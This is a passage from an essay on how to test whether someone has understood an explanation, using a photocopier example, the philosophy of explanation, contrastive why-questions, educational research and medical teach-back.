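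This reply depends on the tester choosing freely from a large set of questions. It is much weaker when the set is small or the explainee knows what is coming, as when an exam reuses last year's problems. In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), the physicist Richard Feynman describes teaching students in Brazil who could say at once how light becomes polarised when it reflects off a material. When he asked them to look through a strip of polarising film at the light coming off the bay, they were astonished to find that it was polarised. They had learned the answer to one question about reflected light but hadn't connected it with the water outside the window.

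A tester who suspects that someone has memorised the answers can change a detail halfway through or combine two questions that usually come separately. These changes make a memorised table of answers less likely to help, though they can never rule out that the person is using one.

### Understanding without the words

A test can also fail people who do understand. If it demands a fluent account, it may measure fluency rather than understanding. An experienced cook may know why a sauce has split and how to rescue it, but say only that it got "too hot" when asked why. Other people lack the language of the test or freeze when questioned.

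Hills's list is open to this objection because it includes the ability to explain something in one's own words. It seems too strict to reply on her behalf that a person who can't put any of it into words has at best a partial understanding. Scriven's example against the idea that explanations need laws was an ink stain on a carpet. A man knows that the stain is there because his knee knocked the desk and tipped over the ink bottle, even if he can't state a single law of mechanics. He could also tell you that the carpet wouldn't have been stained if the bottle had been closed. He understands the stain as well as anyone needs to, and a tester who asked him for the laws would have failed to detect that understanding.

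So the tester should let people answer in whatever way they can. Bob can make the copies instead of describing how, and the cook can rescue a sauce. An explainee who understands may still give a wrong answer because he misheard the question or made an arithmetic mistake, so the tester should ask again in a different form before deciding that he hasn't understood.

### Passing in part

Understanding is a matter of degree, so the test need not give a yes or a no. Most people will answer some new questions and miss others. Walton takes from the AI researcher Roger Schank the idea that understanding runs along a spectrum, from barely making sense of what another person says to the complete empathy of twins or old friends.

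A student who understands only Boyle's law has a partial understanding of how gases behave. Under this law, the pressure of a gas in a closed cylinder multiplied by its volume stays constant as long as the temperature does. She can work out that pushing the piston halfway in will double the pressure, or that letting the gas expand to three times its volume will cut the pressure to a third. But she can't use the law to work out what happens when she heats the cylinder with the piston fixed. She could work out that the pressure rises if she also knew that a gas consists of moving molecules, that their collisions with the walls produce the pressure, and that they move faster when they are hotter.

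Walton reports that the philosophers Dennis Dieks and Henk de Regt use this example to argue that a deeper explanation isn't always easier to understand, since the molecular picture is more complicated than Boyle's law. Whether the student passes depends on which questions the tester counts. She understands how pressure depends on volume, but not yet how it depends on temperature. Saying so is more informative than giving her half a pass. "He understands the photocopier" is similarly vague until Arlene says what she expects Bob to be able to do with it.

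### Answers the explainee could have found alone

A clever person may work out the right answer without understanding the explanation. Researchers found as early as the 1970s that people can often use general knowledge and common sense to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage they haven't read. The visitor to the farm might likewise have known before the explanation that food needs time to digest.

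His answer would still show that he understands, but not that he learned this from the farmer, so a tester also needs to know what he could do beforehand.

She can also choose questions that common sense gets wrong. Suppose most photocopiers take originals face down, but the one in Arlene's office takes them face up. She explained this to Bob by pointing out which side of the sheet the scanner reads. If she then asks him which way up to load a sheet with a letterhead so that the copy comes out on the right side, his experience of other machines will mislead him. A correct answer is therefore much better evidence that he used her explanation.

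The objection goes too far if it treats any thinking by the explainee as outside help. He has to do some thinking to answer a new question, and those who deny that understanding can pass from one person to another say that he always has to. The visitor who combines the farmer's sentence with his own knowledge of digestion has done what a good explanation should enable him to do. Her explanation deserves some credit unless he would have given the same answer without it.

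### Does understanding consist in passing?

Some philosophers define understanding in terms very close to the test. In *Understanding and Its Role in Inquiry*, Rancourt (2016) proposes that someone understands a subject if and only if he can extract the relevant information and use it, with the relevant cognitive capacities, to answer questions in that subject. Hills's view is similar.

Having an ability is different from using it successfully on one occasion. Bob understands the photocopier even when he is asleep, and he would have understood it even if Arlene had never asked him anything. So even if understanding is an ability, passing the test is only evidence of it.

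The memorised table is a problem for any account based only on whether the answers are right, because somebody who has learned the table can answer the questions. Rancourt could say that looking up an answer is not one of the relevant cognitive capacities. This seems right, but it means accepting that the source of the answers matters. Scriven's idea of organised knowledge fits better here, because a person who has learned 192 separate procedures may know nothing about how they are related.

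Bob's answers are only evidence of whether he understands, so besides marking them, Arlene has reason to ask how he reached them, find out whether he has met the question before, and notice whether he can correct himself when the machine does something he didn't expect.

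## Deciding what the explainee should be able to do

Before Arlene chooses questions for Bob, she has to decide which ones he should be able to answer. If he can do every two-sided job in the office after her explanation but has no idea why the machine jams, the explanation has failed only if she meant to teach him about jams.

The scope of the test is the set of questions that an explainee should be able to answer. In *Understanding Understanding*, a framework for testing whether a person or a machine understands a subject, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) also give each question a weight, which can reflect how common, important or difficult it is. They point out that a word like "arithmetic" doesn't fix a scope, because people expect far more of a mathematician with a Fields Medal than of a tenth-grader. But they take the scope as given and leave aside the practical problem of specifying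 one whose boundaries are unclear. A tester has to solve that problem. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) notes that studies of how explanations affect understanding don't always discuss what understanding is or how to evaluate it.

### The words, the explanation and the phenomenon

Suppose a doctor tells a man that his urine is dark because he has a hemolytic anemia. He asks what "hemolytic" means, and she says that something is destroying his red blood cells. Bodlović and colleagues, following Walton, would call her answer a clarification, because it deals with an obscure word rather than a puzzling fact. The man now understands the sentence, but he may not see why losing red blood cells would darken his urine.

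She adds that the destroyed cells release a dark red pigment, and that his kidneys pass some of it into the urine. If he understands this explanation, he can work out that his urine should clear once the destruction stops.

Whether the patient understands the phenomenon, his dark urine, also depends on whether the doctor is right. He would have given the same answers if the real cause had been a large helping of beetroot. His answers show that he understands her explanation, but somebody has to check the diagnosis separately. *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart, 2025) similarly distinguishes understanding a theory from understanding a phenomenon.

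### Mastering a false explanation

The seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis, and the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January. Many people nonetheless believe that summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun then. A pupil who was taught this mistaken explanation can still use it to answer new questions. If someone asks what would happen if the Earth's orbit were a perfect circle, he can work out that there would be no seasons. His answer follows from the explanation, but it is false because the tilt would still cause seasons. He passes if the tester marks his answer against the explanation and fails if she marks it against the facts.

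Most philosophers would say that someone whose explanation of the seasons is false doesn't understand them. Hubert and Malfatti, in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, list "sufficient truth" among five conditions for understanding a phenomenon as well as anyone conceivably could. Their conditions describe an ideal, so they leave open how much someone can understand when their explanation is less true.

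On the other side, de Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, identifies understanding with a skill, the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. He argues that the theory's intelligibility to scientists matters most, meaning that it has qualities they value because these make it easier to build models with. He says that this fits the way practising scientists think and explains how they can gain understanding from idealised or fictional models. One of his examples, which Bodlović and colleagues cite, is Newton's theory of gravity, which needs attractive forces that Einstein's does without. Yet it would be odd to say that a physicist who uses Newton's theory to work out the tides doesn't understand them at all.

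Those who require truth can reply that Newton's theory helps because it is close enough to the truth about tides. The pupil's theory isn't close, since it implies that Australia has its summer in July. De Regt's view is more plausible for false theories that predict well than for ones that don't. Khalifa had earlier criticised de Regt, but in *Should friends and frenemies of understanding be friends?* (2022) he thinks that their apparent disagreement about truth can be defused. His solution relies on voluntarism, roughly the view that people have some choice about how far to believe that successful theories are true.

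A tester can report that a pupil has mastered an explanation of the seasons and that the explanation is false, without deciding whether this counts as understanding. But if she wants him to understand the seasons themselves, she should check the explanation before she tests him on it. She should also ask at least one question whose true answer she knows independently of the explanation, such as when summer begins in Australia.

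### The contrast in the question

The explainee's question also limits what he should be able to answer. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, says that the full form of a why-question is "Why is this the case, in contrast to these alternatives?" and calls the set of alternatives the contrast class. "Because he was hungry" explains why Adam ate the apple rather than giving it back to Eve, but not why he ate it rather than some other fruit in the garden. A tester shouldn't expect someone who has heard only this answer to explain Adam's choice of fruit.

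Some contrasts have no explanation. Van Fraassen returns to paresis, the brain disease that a minority of people with untreated syphilis develop. If a mother asks why her eldest son has it and his brothers don't, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But suppose she asks just after hearing that every member of his country club has untreated syphilis too. Then she wants to know why he got paresis and the other members didn't, and nobody can tell her. A tester who put that question in the scope would be marking her down for not knowing something medicine can't explain.

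According to *Explanation's Many Contrasts*, it is now commonly accepted that most or all explanations involve a contrast, but people often leave it unstated. *I understand, but* (Zaninello, Bodlović et al., 2025) gives the example of Mark, who has a cough that won't go away. Someone may be asking why he has this cough instead of no cough, or instead of a temporary one. "He caught a cold" might answer the first question, but it doesn't explain why he is still coughing.

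People with the same contrast in mind can still want different kinds of cause. Van Fraassen borrows an example from Norwood Russell Hanson about a fatal road accident. A physician would attribute the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake block and a civic planner to the tall shrubbery at the turning. The planner asks what would have happened with the same brakes but a clear view, while the carriage-builder asks what would have happened with the same shrubbery but better brakes. So when a tester asks whether the accident would still have happened, she has to say what she is changing and what she is keeping the same.

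Van Fraassen thinks that interests can select only among scientifically relevant factors. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that his account has no adequate way to enforce this. A tester can avoid the problem by checking that the factor she asks about made a difference.

### What the explainee wants to do

Leake (1991) argues in *Goal-based Explanation Evaluation* that how good an explanation is depends on what someone wants to use it for. He imagines a company that went bankrupt because of bad management and high local taxes, either of which would have been enough. A local politician who wants to prevent more bankruptcies can't control how private firms choose their managers, but he can lower taxes. A shareholder in another company in a low-tax state has more use for the explanation about management.

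The example also shows the danger of fitting an explanation too closely to a purpose. If the politician hears only about taxes and is asked whether lower taxes would have saved this company, he will probably say yes. He will be wrong, because the bad management would have ruined it anyway. Anyone who wants to ask him that question has to make sure he has heard about both causes.

In Leake's longer example, a company's managers announce that there will be no layoffs, and a week later people hear that the company will lay off 20 percent of its work force. Leake lists nine purposes someone might have for asking why. A worker who wants to predict the next layoffs needs a sign to watch for, such as a falling share price. A laid-off worker who is wondering whether to wait for his old job needs to know whether the cause is lasting, like foreign competition, or temporary, like overstocked warehouses.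 A worker who wants to keep his job needs to know of a cause he can do something about, such as the lack of a union. Forming a union might prevent future layoffs, though it would be unlikely to reverse the current ones.

A tester could show charts of share prices to the worker who wants a warning and ask when he would start looking for another job. The tester should instead ask the worker who hopes to form a union what a contract would have to contain, because the question about share prices would not be relevant to his goal.

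Leake also says that a cause helps with prediction only if it makes the event likely, comes early enough to be useful, differs from the normal situation, and can be discovered. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, an engineer could correctly say that flames had burned through a booster and reached the main fuel tank. But by the time anyone sees that, it is too late to call off the launch. Cold weather, which had made the booster's seals brittle, is a usable warning. So an official who approves launches should be able to tell from a weather forecast which days are risky, and reciting the stages of the explosion is not enough.

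Leake built these ideas into a computer program that judged about 30 explanations of events in simple stories, with a human user telling it the purpose. He didn't study whether people understood the explanations, so his work helps a tester choose a scope but doesn't show how people do on the test.

### Being able to say and being able to do

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two results of a successful explanation. "Comprehension" is knowing that something is so, and "enabledness" is knowing how to do or decide something. Each can range from shallow to deep.

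One of their examples is a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles". A counter starts at 99. As long as it is above zero, the program prints a verse and lowers the counter by one. Programmers call this kind of repetition a while-loop. The four levels for someone learning about it are roughly these:

| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Can say that the program repeats the verse as long as the counter is above zero | Can say that each verse changes the number on which the repetition depends, and notices that the program will print "1 bottles" |
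| Enabledness | Can make the program start at 77 or count down in twos | Can rearrange the program, using several loops, so that it prints "1 bottle" |

Buschmeier and colleagues suggest testing shallow comprehension by asking for a summary. To test enabledness, they would set tasks and let people use their usual aids, such as a web search. Tasks very similar to those in the explanation test shallower enabledness, and modified tasks test deeper enabledness. Someone who completes a task but can't say why or how probably has shallow comprehension, though they may also be moving toward deeper comprehension. Buschmeier and colleagues cite research in which learners who failed mathematical problems and couldn't explain their solutions still made gestures that conveyed relevant information.

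The song program shows why the tester's choice of level matters. A learner can make it count down in twos by changing one number. But the counter starts at 99, so it will then go from 1 to −1, and the song will end with "−1 bottles". If the tester asks only for the change, she will learn whether he can edit the program. To find out whether he can follow what it does, she can ask him beforehand what the last line will be.

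The boundaries between the levels aren't sharp, and Buschmeier and colleagues think that comprehension and enabledness usually grow together. But a person can have one without the other. Native speakers of English know when to say "I am reading" and when to say "I read", though many couldn't explain the choice. Someone else may know a great deal about fibres and spinning wheels and be unable to spin a stable thread. If the purpose is to talk or to make yarn, a written exam would give the wrong result in both cases, because those speakers would fail and the person who can't spin would pass.

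Often the explainee needs only a single fact or action, and a long explanation would just annoy him.

### When only this patient matters

Bodlović and colleagues object that some people who ask for explanations aren't seeking understanding. Their example is a doctor using an AI system to diagnose the woman with dark urine, a high fever and a dry cough. The doctor first asks why the patient has these symptoms, but once she has the system's diagnosis, she asks why it couldn't be leukemia instead. The system answers with blood findings that leukemia wouldn't explain, including an antibody that makes red blood cells clump together.

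By now the doctor is asking whether the diagnosis is right, and she wants an argument for it in this patient's case. Bodlović and colleagues think it would be strange to judge the exchange by whether she can now reason about similar patients, since she didn't ask about them.

They also doubt that understanding is a strict enough goal for her. If de Regt is right, a false diagnosis could give her understanding. They argue that on Hills's account, a system could understand why a diagnosis is correct even if it had ignored a relevant symptom, provided that symptom happened to be misleading. A doctor shouldn't be satisfied with understanding that allows this.

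Then they notice that luck can also favour understanding. Suppose the system reasons correctly about this woman but would go wrong with any other set of symptoms. Even a doctor concerned only with this woman has good reason to care how the system does with other patients, because she can't tell from the diagnosis alone that this is the one case it gets right.

Bodlović and colleagues concede that questions about changed facts sometimes matter, because the answers can show whether the doctor can weigh this patient's evidence and rule out leukemia. But they value understanding only so far as it helps the doctor reach the right diagnosis. Stuart, by contrast, gives the example of a doctor who increases her understanding by using AI to work out one patient's symptoms.

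Their objection is best taken as a warning against setting the scope too wide. For a doctor treating a patient, the scope should cover the evidence for the diagnosis, the alternative diagnoses and the reasons for excluding them, and anything in the notes that might be wrong. A medical student who hears the same explanation should also be able to handle other patients. Someone who wants to know what actually led the system to its answer needs a faithful explanation, and her scope would be questions about the system.

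### Writing down the scope

Two testers can reasonably choose different scopes for the same explanation. But a tester could make anyone pass by narrowing the scope to one easy question. Leyton-Brown and Shoham say that their framework is useful for sets of questions that match a natural domain, and that such domains are never small. Bob's copying jobs hardly amount to a domain, but he needs to be able to do them, so the scope should at least cover the jobs he is likely to meet.

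The tester should write the scope down before she asks anything, because afterwards she may be tempted to leave out whatever the explainee got wrong. She should also report it with the result. She can draw it up as follows:

1. Write out the question that the explanation answers, with its contrast. Arlene might write "How does someone make two-sided copies on this machine, rather than one-sided ones?"
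2. Write down what the explainee will use the answer for. Bob has to copy handouts for meetings without calling Arlene.
3. Decide whether he needs to understand the words, the explanation or the phenomenon. If it is the phenomenon, check that the explanation is true. Arlene can follow her own instructions at the machine and see what comes out.
4. Decide whether he should be able to say something, do something or both, and how far the tasks may depart from the examples in the explanation. Bob only has to make the copies, but he should be able to do it with originals that Arlene didn't mention.
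5. List what can vary and what stays fixed. Bob's originals may be one-sided or two-sided, his copies likewise, and the paper may be one of two sizes, which makes eight jobs. His handouts are never in colour, so Arlene leaves colour out.
6. For each item, ask whether the explainee could work out the answer from the explanation and what he already knew. If he couldn't but needs to, add to the explanation before testing him. If he doesn't need to, cross the item out.
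7. Give the most weight to the questions that matter most, and allow for natural rewordings of each. Decide too where "I don't know" is a good answer. Leyton-Brown and Shoham would mark it very low for 1 + 1 but high for a famous unsolved problem. If the photocopier shows a fault code that Arlene never mentioned, Bob should say that he doesn't know what it means.
8. Count the questions. Arlene can try Bob on all eight jobs, but with a much larger scope she would have to take a sample.

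## Choosing the questions and tasks

Arlene has listed the copying jobs that Bob should be able to do. She now needs questions and tasks that he is unlikely to get right unless he understands the machine.

Suppose her explanation went like this. Bob puts his one-sided originals in the feeder face up, because the scanner reads the upper side first, and chooses the setting "1→2". The first number is how many sides of each original the machine reads, and the second is how many sides of each copy it prints on. To make a two-sided copy, the machine prints one page, pulls the sheet back in, turns it over and prints the next page on the other side.

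| Kind of item | What Arlene asks | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Restating | "In your own words, how does the machine get two pages onto one sheet?" | It prints one page, flips the sheet and prints the next page on the back. |
| Predicting | "If you copy seven one-sided pages with 1→2, what will come out?" | Four sheets, the last with a blank back |
| Saying what a change would do | "What if the machine pulled the sheet back in but didn't turn it over?" | Page 2 would land on top of page 1, and the back would stay blank. |
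| Applying it to a new case | "Here is a two-sided handout. Make me a two-sided copy." | He chooses 2→2. |
| Finding a fault | "Someone copied six one-sided pages and got six sheets with blank backs. What went wrong?" | The setting was 1→1, or it was 2→2 and the machine copied the blank backs too. |
| Spotting a wrong explanation | "A colleague says 1→2 means two copies of each page. Is he right?" | No. Six pages would then give twelve sheets, but they give three. |
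| Explaining to a third person | "Show the new intern how to make two-sided copies." | The intern can make them, and Bob can answer her questions. |

Bob can restate Arlene's explanation or pass it on to the intern from memory, but he has to work out the other five answers.

### Restating

A restatement is mainly useful for revealing mistakes. If Bob says that the machine prints both sides at once, Arlene knows what to correct. A correct restatement shows that he remembers the explanation and can rephrase it, but he may still not understand it, like the boy who could repeat why his house burned down.

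In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) distinguished paraphrases from explanations in what pupils said while reading about the heart. The pupils read that the septum divides the heart lengthwise, and that the right side pumps blood to the lungs and the left side pumps it to the rest of the body. When a pupil said "separates" instead of "divides", the researchers counted it as a paraphrase. But one pupil added that the septum is like a wall that stops the blood on the two sides from mixing. The text hadn't said this, and they counted it as an explanation. Arlene can listen for the same thing. If Bob remarks that an odd number of pages will leave a blank side at the end, he has gone beyond what she told him.

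Arlene can also make her question harder to answer from memory. Barman and colleagues suggest varying the contrast in a why-question so that a memorised answer no longer fits. Arlene might ask why page 2 ends up on the back of page 1 rather than on a separate sheet, and then why it ends up there rather than on top of page 1.

Someone who understands an explanation may still restate it poorly. They may lack the words, or they may leave out half of it because it seems silly to repeat it to the person who just gave it.

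### Predictions and changes

In *Evaluating Understanding*, Bieger and Thórisson propose four kinds of test for whether an AI system understands something: predicting it, achieving goals with it, explaining it, and creating or recreating it. They consider prediction alone the least thorough test, because a system can often predict well just from knowing which things occur together. Similarly, if Bob has noticed that the pile of copies is always half as thick as the pile of originals, he can get the answer for seven pages by dividing by two and rounding up.

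He can't do this when Arlene asks what would happen if the sheet didn't turn over, because he has never seen that happen. He has to picture the sheet's path through the machine. But she should ask exactly what would be on the paper, because anybody can say that the copies would come out wrong.

Barman and colleagues distinguish between altering a quantity and bringing in something from outside. For a weight bouncing on a spring, the tester can ask what a stiffer spring would do or what would happen if the spring broke. Changing the number of pages is like changing the stiffness, and Bob may have a rule of thumb for it. The failure to turn the sheet is more like the broken spring.

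People who understand can fail both kinds of question. If Arlene asks what would happen if a sheet didn't turn over, Bob could correctly answer that a real photocopier might stop and show an error, so she should ask him to suppose that it carried on printing. Some predictions also require too much calculation. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* points out that a person can understand why a plane stays up (the wings turn the air one way and the lift pushes the other way) without being able to calculate whether a particular plane is going fast enough, which requires adding up the air pressure over its whole surface. The paper concludes that it is too strict to require people who understand something to solve problems with it.

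This is a good objection to demanding exact numbers, but a tester can ask for the direction of an effect instead. De Regt's own test for whether scientists find a theory intelligible requires only that they recognise its typical consequences without exact calculation. For example, a tester could ask whether a plane would still climb if its wings turned the air upwards instead of downwards.

A wrong prediction also doesn't show what the person failed to understand. If Bob says that seven pages will give seven sheets, he may have misread the setting or may not know that the machine can print on the back. For this reason, Bieger and Thórisson recommend asking about the parts separately.

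### New cases

The two-sided handout is the task most like what Bob needs the explanation for. If he chooses 2→2, he has probably understood what the two numbers mean, though he may not know how the machine turns the paper. He might also have found the setting by trial and error, so Arlene should watch him do it.

Success on familiar tasks can hide gaps in understanding. The Carnegie Foundation's *The Assessment of "Understanding"* (2008) describes a doctoral project in which advanced graduate students in mathematics and science education were asked why long division works. All of them could divide, but few could explain the procedure. In studies at Johns Hopkins University, first-year physics students solved fairly sophisticated problems about moving bodies, but many couldn't draw the path of an object cut loose from a swinging pendulum, even though their own equations implied it.

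The new case has to differ from the old one in a way that matters. The Carnegie Foundation essay cites a study in which Michelene Chi and her colleagues asked physics students and professors to sort textbook problems. The students tended to put problems about pulleys together, while the professors grouped problems by the physical law they illustrated. A set of one-sided photographs may look new to Bob, but copying them is the same job as before. A two-sided handout is a better test because it may need a different setting even if it looks just like his usual ones.

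The order of the tasks probably matters too. Wolfe and Bowdle (2024), in *Textbase and situation model representations as educational constructs*, review studies in which students practised mathematics problems. Students who practised one type at a time did well on those problems, but students who practised the types in mixed order did better on new problems and after delays of a week or more. The mixed order made them work out which formula each problem needed. A tester who sets five tasks of the same kind in a row gives the explainee that choice only once, so she should mix different kinds.

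The explainer can also ask the explainee to invent a case, which is a stricter test than solving one, according to the Carnegie Foundation essay. For example, Arlene could ask Bob for a job that the 1→2 setting would get wrong. If he understands the setting, he can suggest a two-sided original, whose backs the machine would leave out.

Someone who understands an explanation may fail a new case because he lacks some other skill or fact. Bob might know which setting he wants but not be able to find it on the screen. Arlene can point to the menu without giving away the answer.

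### Faults and wrong explanations

To find a fault, Bob has to work backwards from the result to its cause. His answer is harder to mark than a prediction, because several causes can have the same result. For example, either of two settings could have produced the six sheets with blank backs. Bieger and Thórisson note that even someone who fully understands a system can't always identify the right cause from its effects. Arlene should accept either answer, and if Bob gives both, he has followed the paper through the machine with particular care.

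Bob can also give a right answer by luck. "Check the settings" is good advice for almost any photocopier problem, so she should ask which setting he suspects and how it would produce those sheets.

An explainer can test whether a learner sees what the right explanation rules out by offering a wrong one and asking whether it is correct. The learner has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, and if every explanation offered is wrong, he will soon learn to say no. The explainer should therefore mix in some correct explanations and ask the learner for his reasons.

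He might also reject the wrong explanation just because it doesn't sound like hers. To prevent this, she can word a wrong explanation like her own and a right one differently. The wrong one could be "The machine turns the original over and prints the next page on the other side", which is nearly what she said, except that the machine has to turn the copy. The right one could be "Each sheet goes past the printer twice".

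People can notice that two statements differ without knowing what follows from the difference. The Carnegie Foundation essay reports that many of the American teachers Liping Ma studied confused dividing by one half with dividing by two. They could see that the wording differed, but they couldn't explain the difference or how it would change the answer. Six divided by two is 3, while six divided by one half is 12. Likewise, when Bob says that 1→2 doesn't mean two copies of each page, Arlene should ask him how many sheets there would be if it did.

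Bob may go along with a wrong explanation out of politeness, especially if Arlene says it came from the boss, so it is better not to say whose it is.

### Explaining to a third person

The Carnegie Foundation essay describes an exam question that its author still remembered 30 years later. The question asked how he would explain factor analysis, a statistical method, to his mother. He struggled with it because it made him think about what the method meant. Someone explaining a subject to a beginner can't rely on its technical terms.

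But Bob could pass by repeating Arlene's instructions to the intern, who may then make perfect copies. The task requires more than restating them only if the intern asks questions. If she asks what to do with originals that are already two-sided, for example, he has to answer a new question that Arlene didn't choose.

The intern's success is also a poor measure of Bob's understanding. Mario Krenn and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a human or machine teacher should count as understanding a theory if, after a lesson, a referee can't tell the teacher's explanations from the student's. Barman and colleagues object that a teacher who understands the theory may fail because the student is bad. If the teacher and student are wrong in the same way, the referee can't tell their explanations apart, so the teacher passes. Barman and colleagues would test the teacher separately, and test the student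 before and after the lesson with different questions. Arlene can also test Bob separately by asking him her own questions and using the intern only as a source of extra ones.

Explaining may also improve the explainer's understanding. Chi and colleagues cite a review of 19 studies of small groups learning mathematics or computer science. Students who gave detailed explanations tended to do better, but receiving them was seldom related to doing better. This may be partly because better students explain more. Still, if Arlene wants to know what Bob learned from her explanation, she should have him explain it to the intern last.

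According to the Carnegie Foundation essay, a student may understand something without managing every kind of task on its shorter list, but a student who can do none of them almost certainly doesn't understand, and one who does all of them flawlessly almost certainly does. Arlene won't have time for all seven items. If she can use only two, the new case and the sheet that doesn't turn over are a good pair, because the first is a job Bob will have to do and the second is hard to answer without a picture of how the machine works.

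### Evidence that memory and understanding come apart

Psychologists who study reading have tested memory and understanding separately. Many of them follow Walter Kintsch, who distinguished the "textbase", a reader's memory of what a text said, from the "situation model", their idea of what the text is about, which also draws on what the reader already knew. Wolfe and Bowdle say that multiple-choice, true/false and fill-in questions are often better for testing the textbase, and open questions for testing the situation model.

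Danielle McNamara, Kintsch and two colleagues used both kinds of measure in *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (1996). Felicelli (2011) summarises their two experiments with school pupils in *ENG 574*, a course blog. In the first, 36 pupils read one of three versions of a biology textbook passage: the original (590 words), a revision that clarified the subtopics (821 words), or one that also explained how the ideas were connected (1,167 words). Pupils who read the 821-word version did better than those who read the original. The longest version didn't always help as much, perhaps because weaker readers struggled with its length.

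In the second experiment, 56 pupils read one of four versions of a text about heart disease. To make a version more coherent, the researchers replaced pronouns with nouns, added connecting words, and linked unfamiliar ideas to familiar ones. Some of their questions were about a single sentence, while others required pupils to connect several sentences, combine the text with outside knowledge, or use the information to solve a problem in a new setting. The pupils also sorted terms from the text into groups.

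Felicelli reports that pupils who knew little about the subject needed a coherent text to do well on the problems, the sorting task and the questions that connected sentences, while pupils who knew more did better on these with a less coherent text. The researchers thought that the knowledgeable pupils learned more because they filled the gaps themselves. The benefit appeared on these measures of the situation model but not in what pupils could recall or in their answers about single sentences, so a tester who used only those last two measures would have missed it. But the finding comes from small groups, since only about 14 of the 56 pupils read each of the four versions, and the researchers then divided those pupils by what they already knew.

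In *The Instructive Animation* (1992), Richard Mayer and Richard Anderson taught college students how a bicycle pump or a car's brakes work, using an animation and a spoken explanation. Some students got the two together, and others got one after the other. A retention test measured how much of the explanation they remembered. A problem-solving test included questions such as what might be wrong if you pump several times and no air comes out. Both groups remembered about the same amount, but the students who got the animation and explanation together solved the problems better. If Mayer and Anderson had given only the retention test, the two ways of teaching would have looked about equally good.

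Chi and colleagues compared two groups of eighth-graders who read 101 sentences about blood circulation. They asked 14 pupils to explain each sentence as they read, and 10 others to read the text twice. All the pupils answered questions before and after reading, and could look back at the text during the final test.

The questions ranged from recall to inference. The easiest asked for facts stated in the text, such as what hemoglobin transports. Harder ones asked why a hole in the septum would make oxygen delivery to the body less efficient, or why the vein from the lungs to the heart has no valve. Another asked how a snake bite on the ankle can kill someone quickly if the venom paralyses muscles. To answer it, a pupil had to realise that the blood flows in a closed loop and carries the venom to the rest of the body.

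The pupils who explained improved by 32 percentage points overall, compared with 22 for those who read the text twice. On the harder questions, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. Chi and colleagues call the second difference more dramatic, and it is proportionally larger, but both gaps are about ten points. The figures are therefore better evidence that explaining helps pupils learn than that it especially helps them understand. The pupils who explained also spent about two hours on the text on average, while the others spent just over one, and the extra time may account for some of their advantage.

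A more useful comparison here is within the group that explained. Chi and colleagues compared the four pupils who had explained most with four who had explained much less. The text stated what 11 parts of the circulatory system are for, and left pupils to work out the purpose of 11 others. Both sets of pupils did equally well on the stated purposes. On the others, those who had explained most got 10.5 out of 11 right on average, and those who had explained much less got 7.8. Eight pupils are very few, and the ones who explained more may have been better at biology to begin with, but the difference appeared only when pupils had to work out the purpose themselves.

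A later review, *Eliciting explanations* (2016), reports that in a growing number of studies, asking people to explain helped them learn some things but hindered them in learning others. A test with only one kind of question could therefore make the same lesson look like a success or a failure, depending on which kind it used.

### Teach-back in medicine

Doctors and nurses use restatement as a test in a method called teach-back. After explaining a treatment, the nurse asks the patient to say in his own words what he has to do. If he gets it wrong, she explains it differently and asks again.

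Many doctors don't check whether their patients have understood them. For *Closing the Loop* (2003), Schillinger and colleagues recorded visits by patients with diabetes who had trouble understanding health information. The doctors introduced 124 new concepts but checked the patients' understanding of only 15.

Reviews of teach-back are mostly favourable. Ha Dinh and colleagues (2016) reviewed 12 studies of people with chronic diseases, four of which reported that patients knew more about their disease. Five reported fewer hospital stays or readmissions, though the differences weren't always statistically significant. One study of heart failure found no improvement in quality of life. Talevski and colleagues (2020) reviewed 20 studies and found benefits in most of them. In a randomised trial by Griffey and colleagues (2015), emergency patients who had gone through teach-back understood their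 medication and follow-up care better than other patients, but didn't feel they had understood more.

These studies looked at whether teach-back helps patients, which is a separate question from whether a good answer shows that the patient understands. Teach-back could help even if it were a poor test of understanding, because hearing the instructions again, saying them aloud and having mistakes corrected should all help the patient remember them.

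Suppose a nurse tells a patient that his new tablets make his blood clot more slowly, and that he should take one every evening and avoid aspirin, which also makes bleeding more likely. He says, "One at night, no aspirin, because I'd bleed more easily." This is a good paraphrase, but he may have produced it entirely from memory. If she then asks whether he would mention the tablets to a dentist who is about to pull a tooth, he has to realize for himself that pulling a tooth causes bleeding. A patient who says there is no need to mention them has remembered the explanation without connecting it to anything else.

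The timing of teach-back also makes it easier for patients to answer from memory, because they usually answer within minutes. Wolfe and Bowdle report that the textbase fades faster than the situation model, so a patient who explains the treatment well on the phone a week later is probably relying less on the nurse's words.

Memory is sometimes enough. If a patient only has to take one tablet every evening, the nurse mainly needs to know that he will remember to do it, and teach-back is a sensible check. If he also has to handle situations that she can't list in advance, she should still start with teach-back, because a misremembered dose can be dangerous even if he understands the reason for it. Then she can ask how he would handle a situation she hasn't covered, such as a visit to the dentist.

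## Running the test as a dialogue

After Bob says "I see", Arlene still has to decide when to ask the questions she has prepared, what to do if he gets one wrong, and when to let him go back to work. Walton and several computer scientists have drawn up rules for such conversations. Much of this work is meant for software that explains things, but people can follow the rules too.

### Walton's three stages

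Walton's 2011 system has an opening stage, an explanation stage and a closing stage. Each kind of move has preconditions and limits what can come next.

In the opening stage, the two parties settle what needs explaining. According to Arioua and Madalina Croitoru, who later extended the system, the explainer starts by stating something that both parties believe, and the explainee asks her to explain it. For example, Arlene might say that the photocopier makes two-sided copies, and Bob might ask how.

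In the explanation stage, Arlene must either attempt an explanation or admit that she doesn't have one. If she attempts one, Bob can tell her that he understands or ask for more.

In the closing stage, the conversation becomes an examination dialogue. Until then, Bob has asked the questions and Arlene has tried to help as much as possible. Now Arlene asks the questions, and too much help from her would spoil the test.

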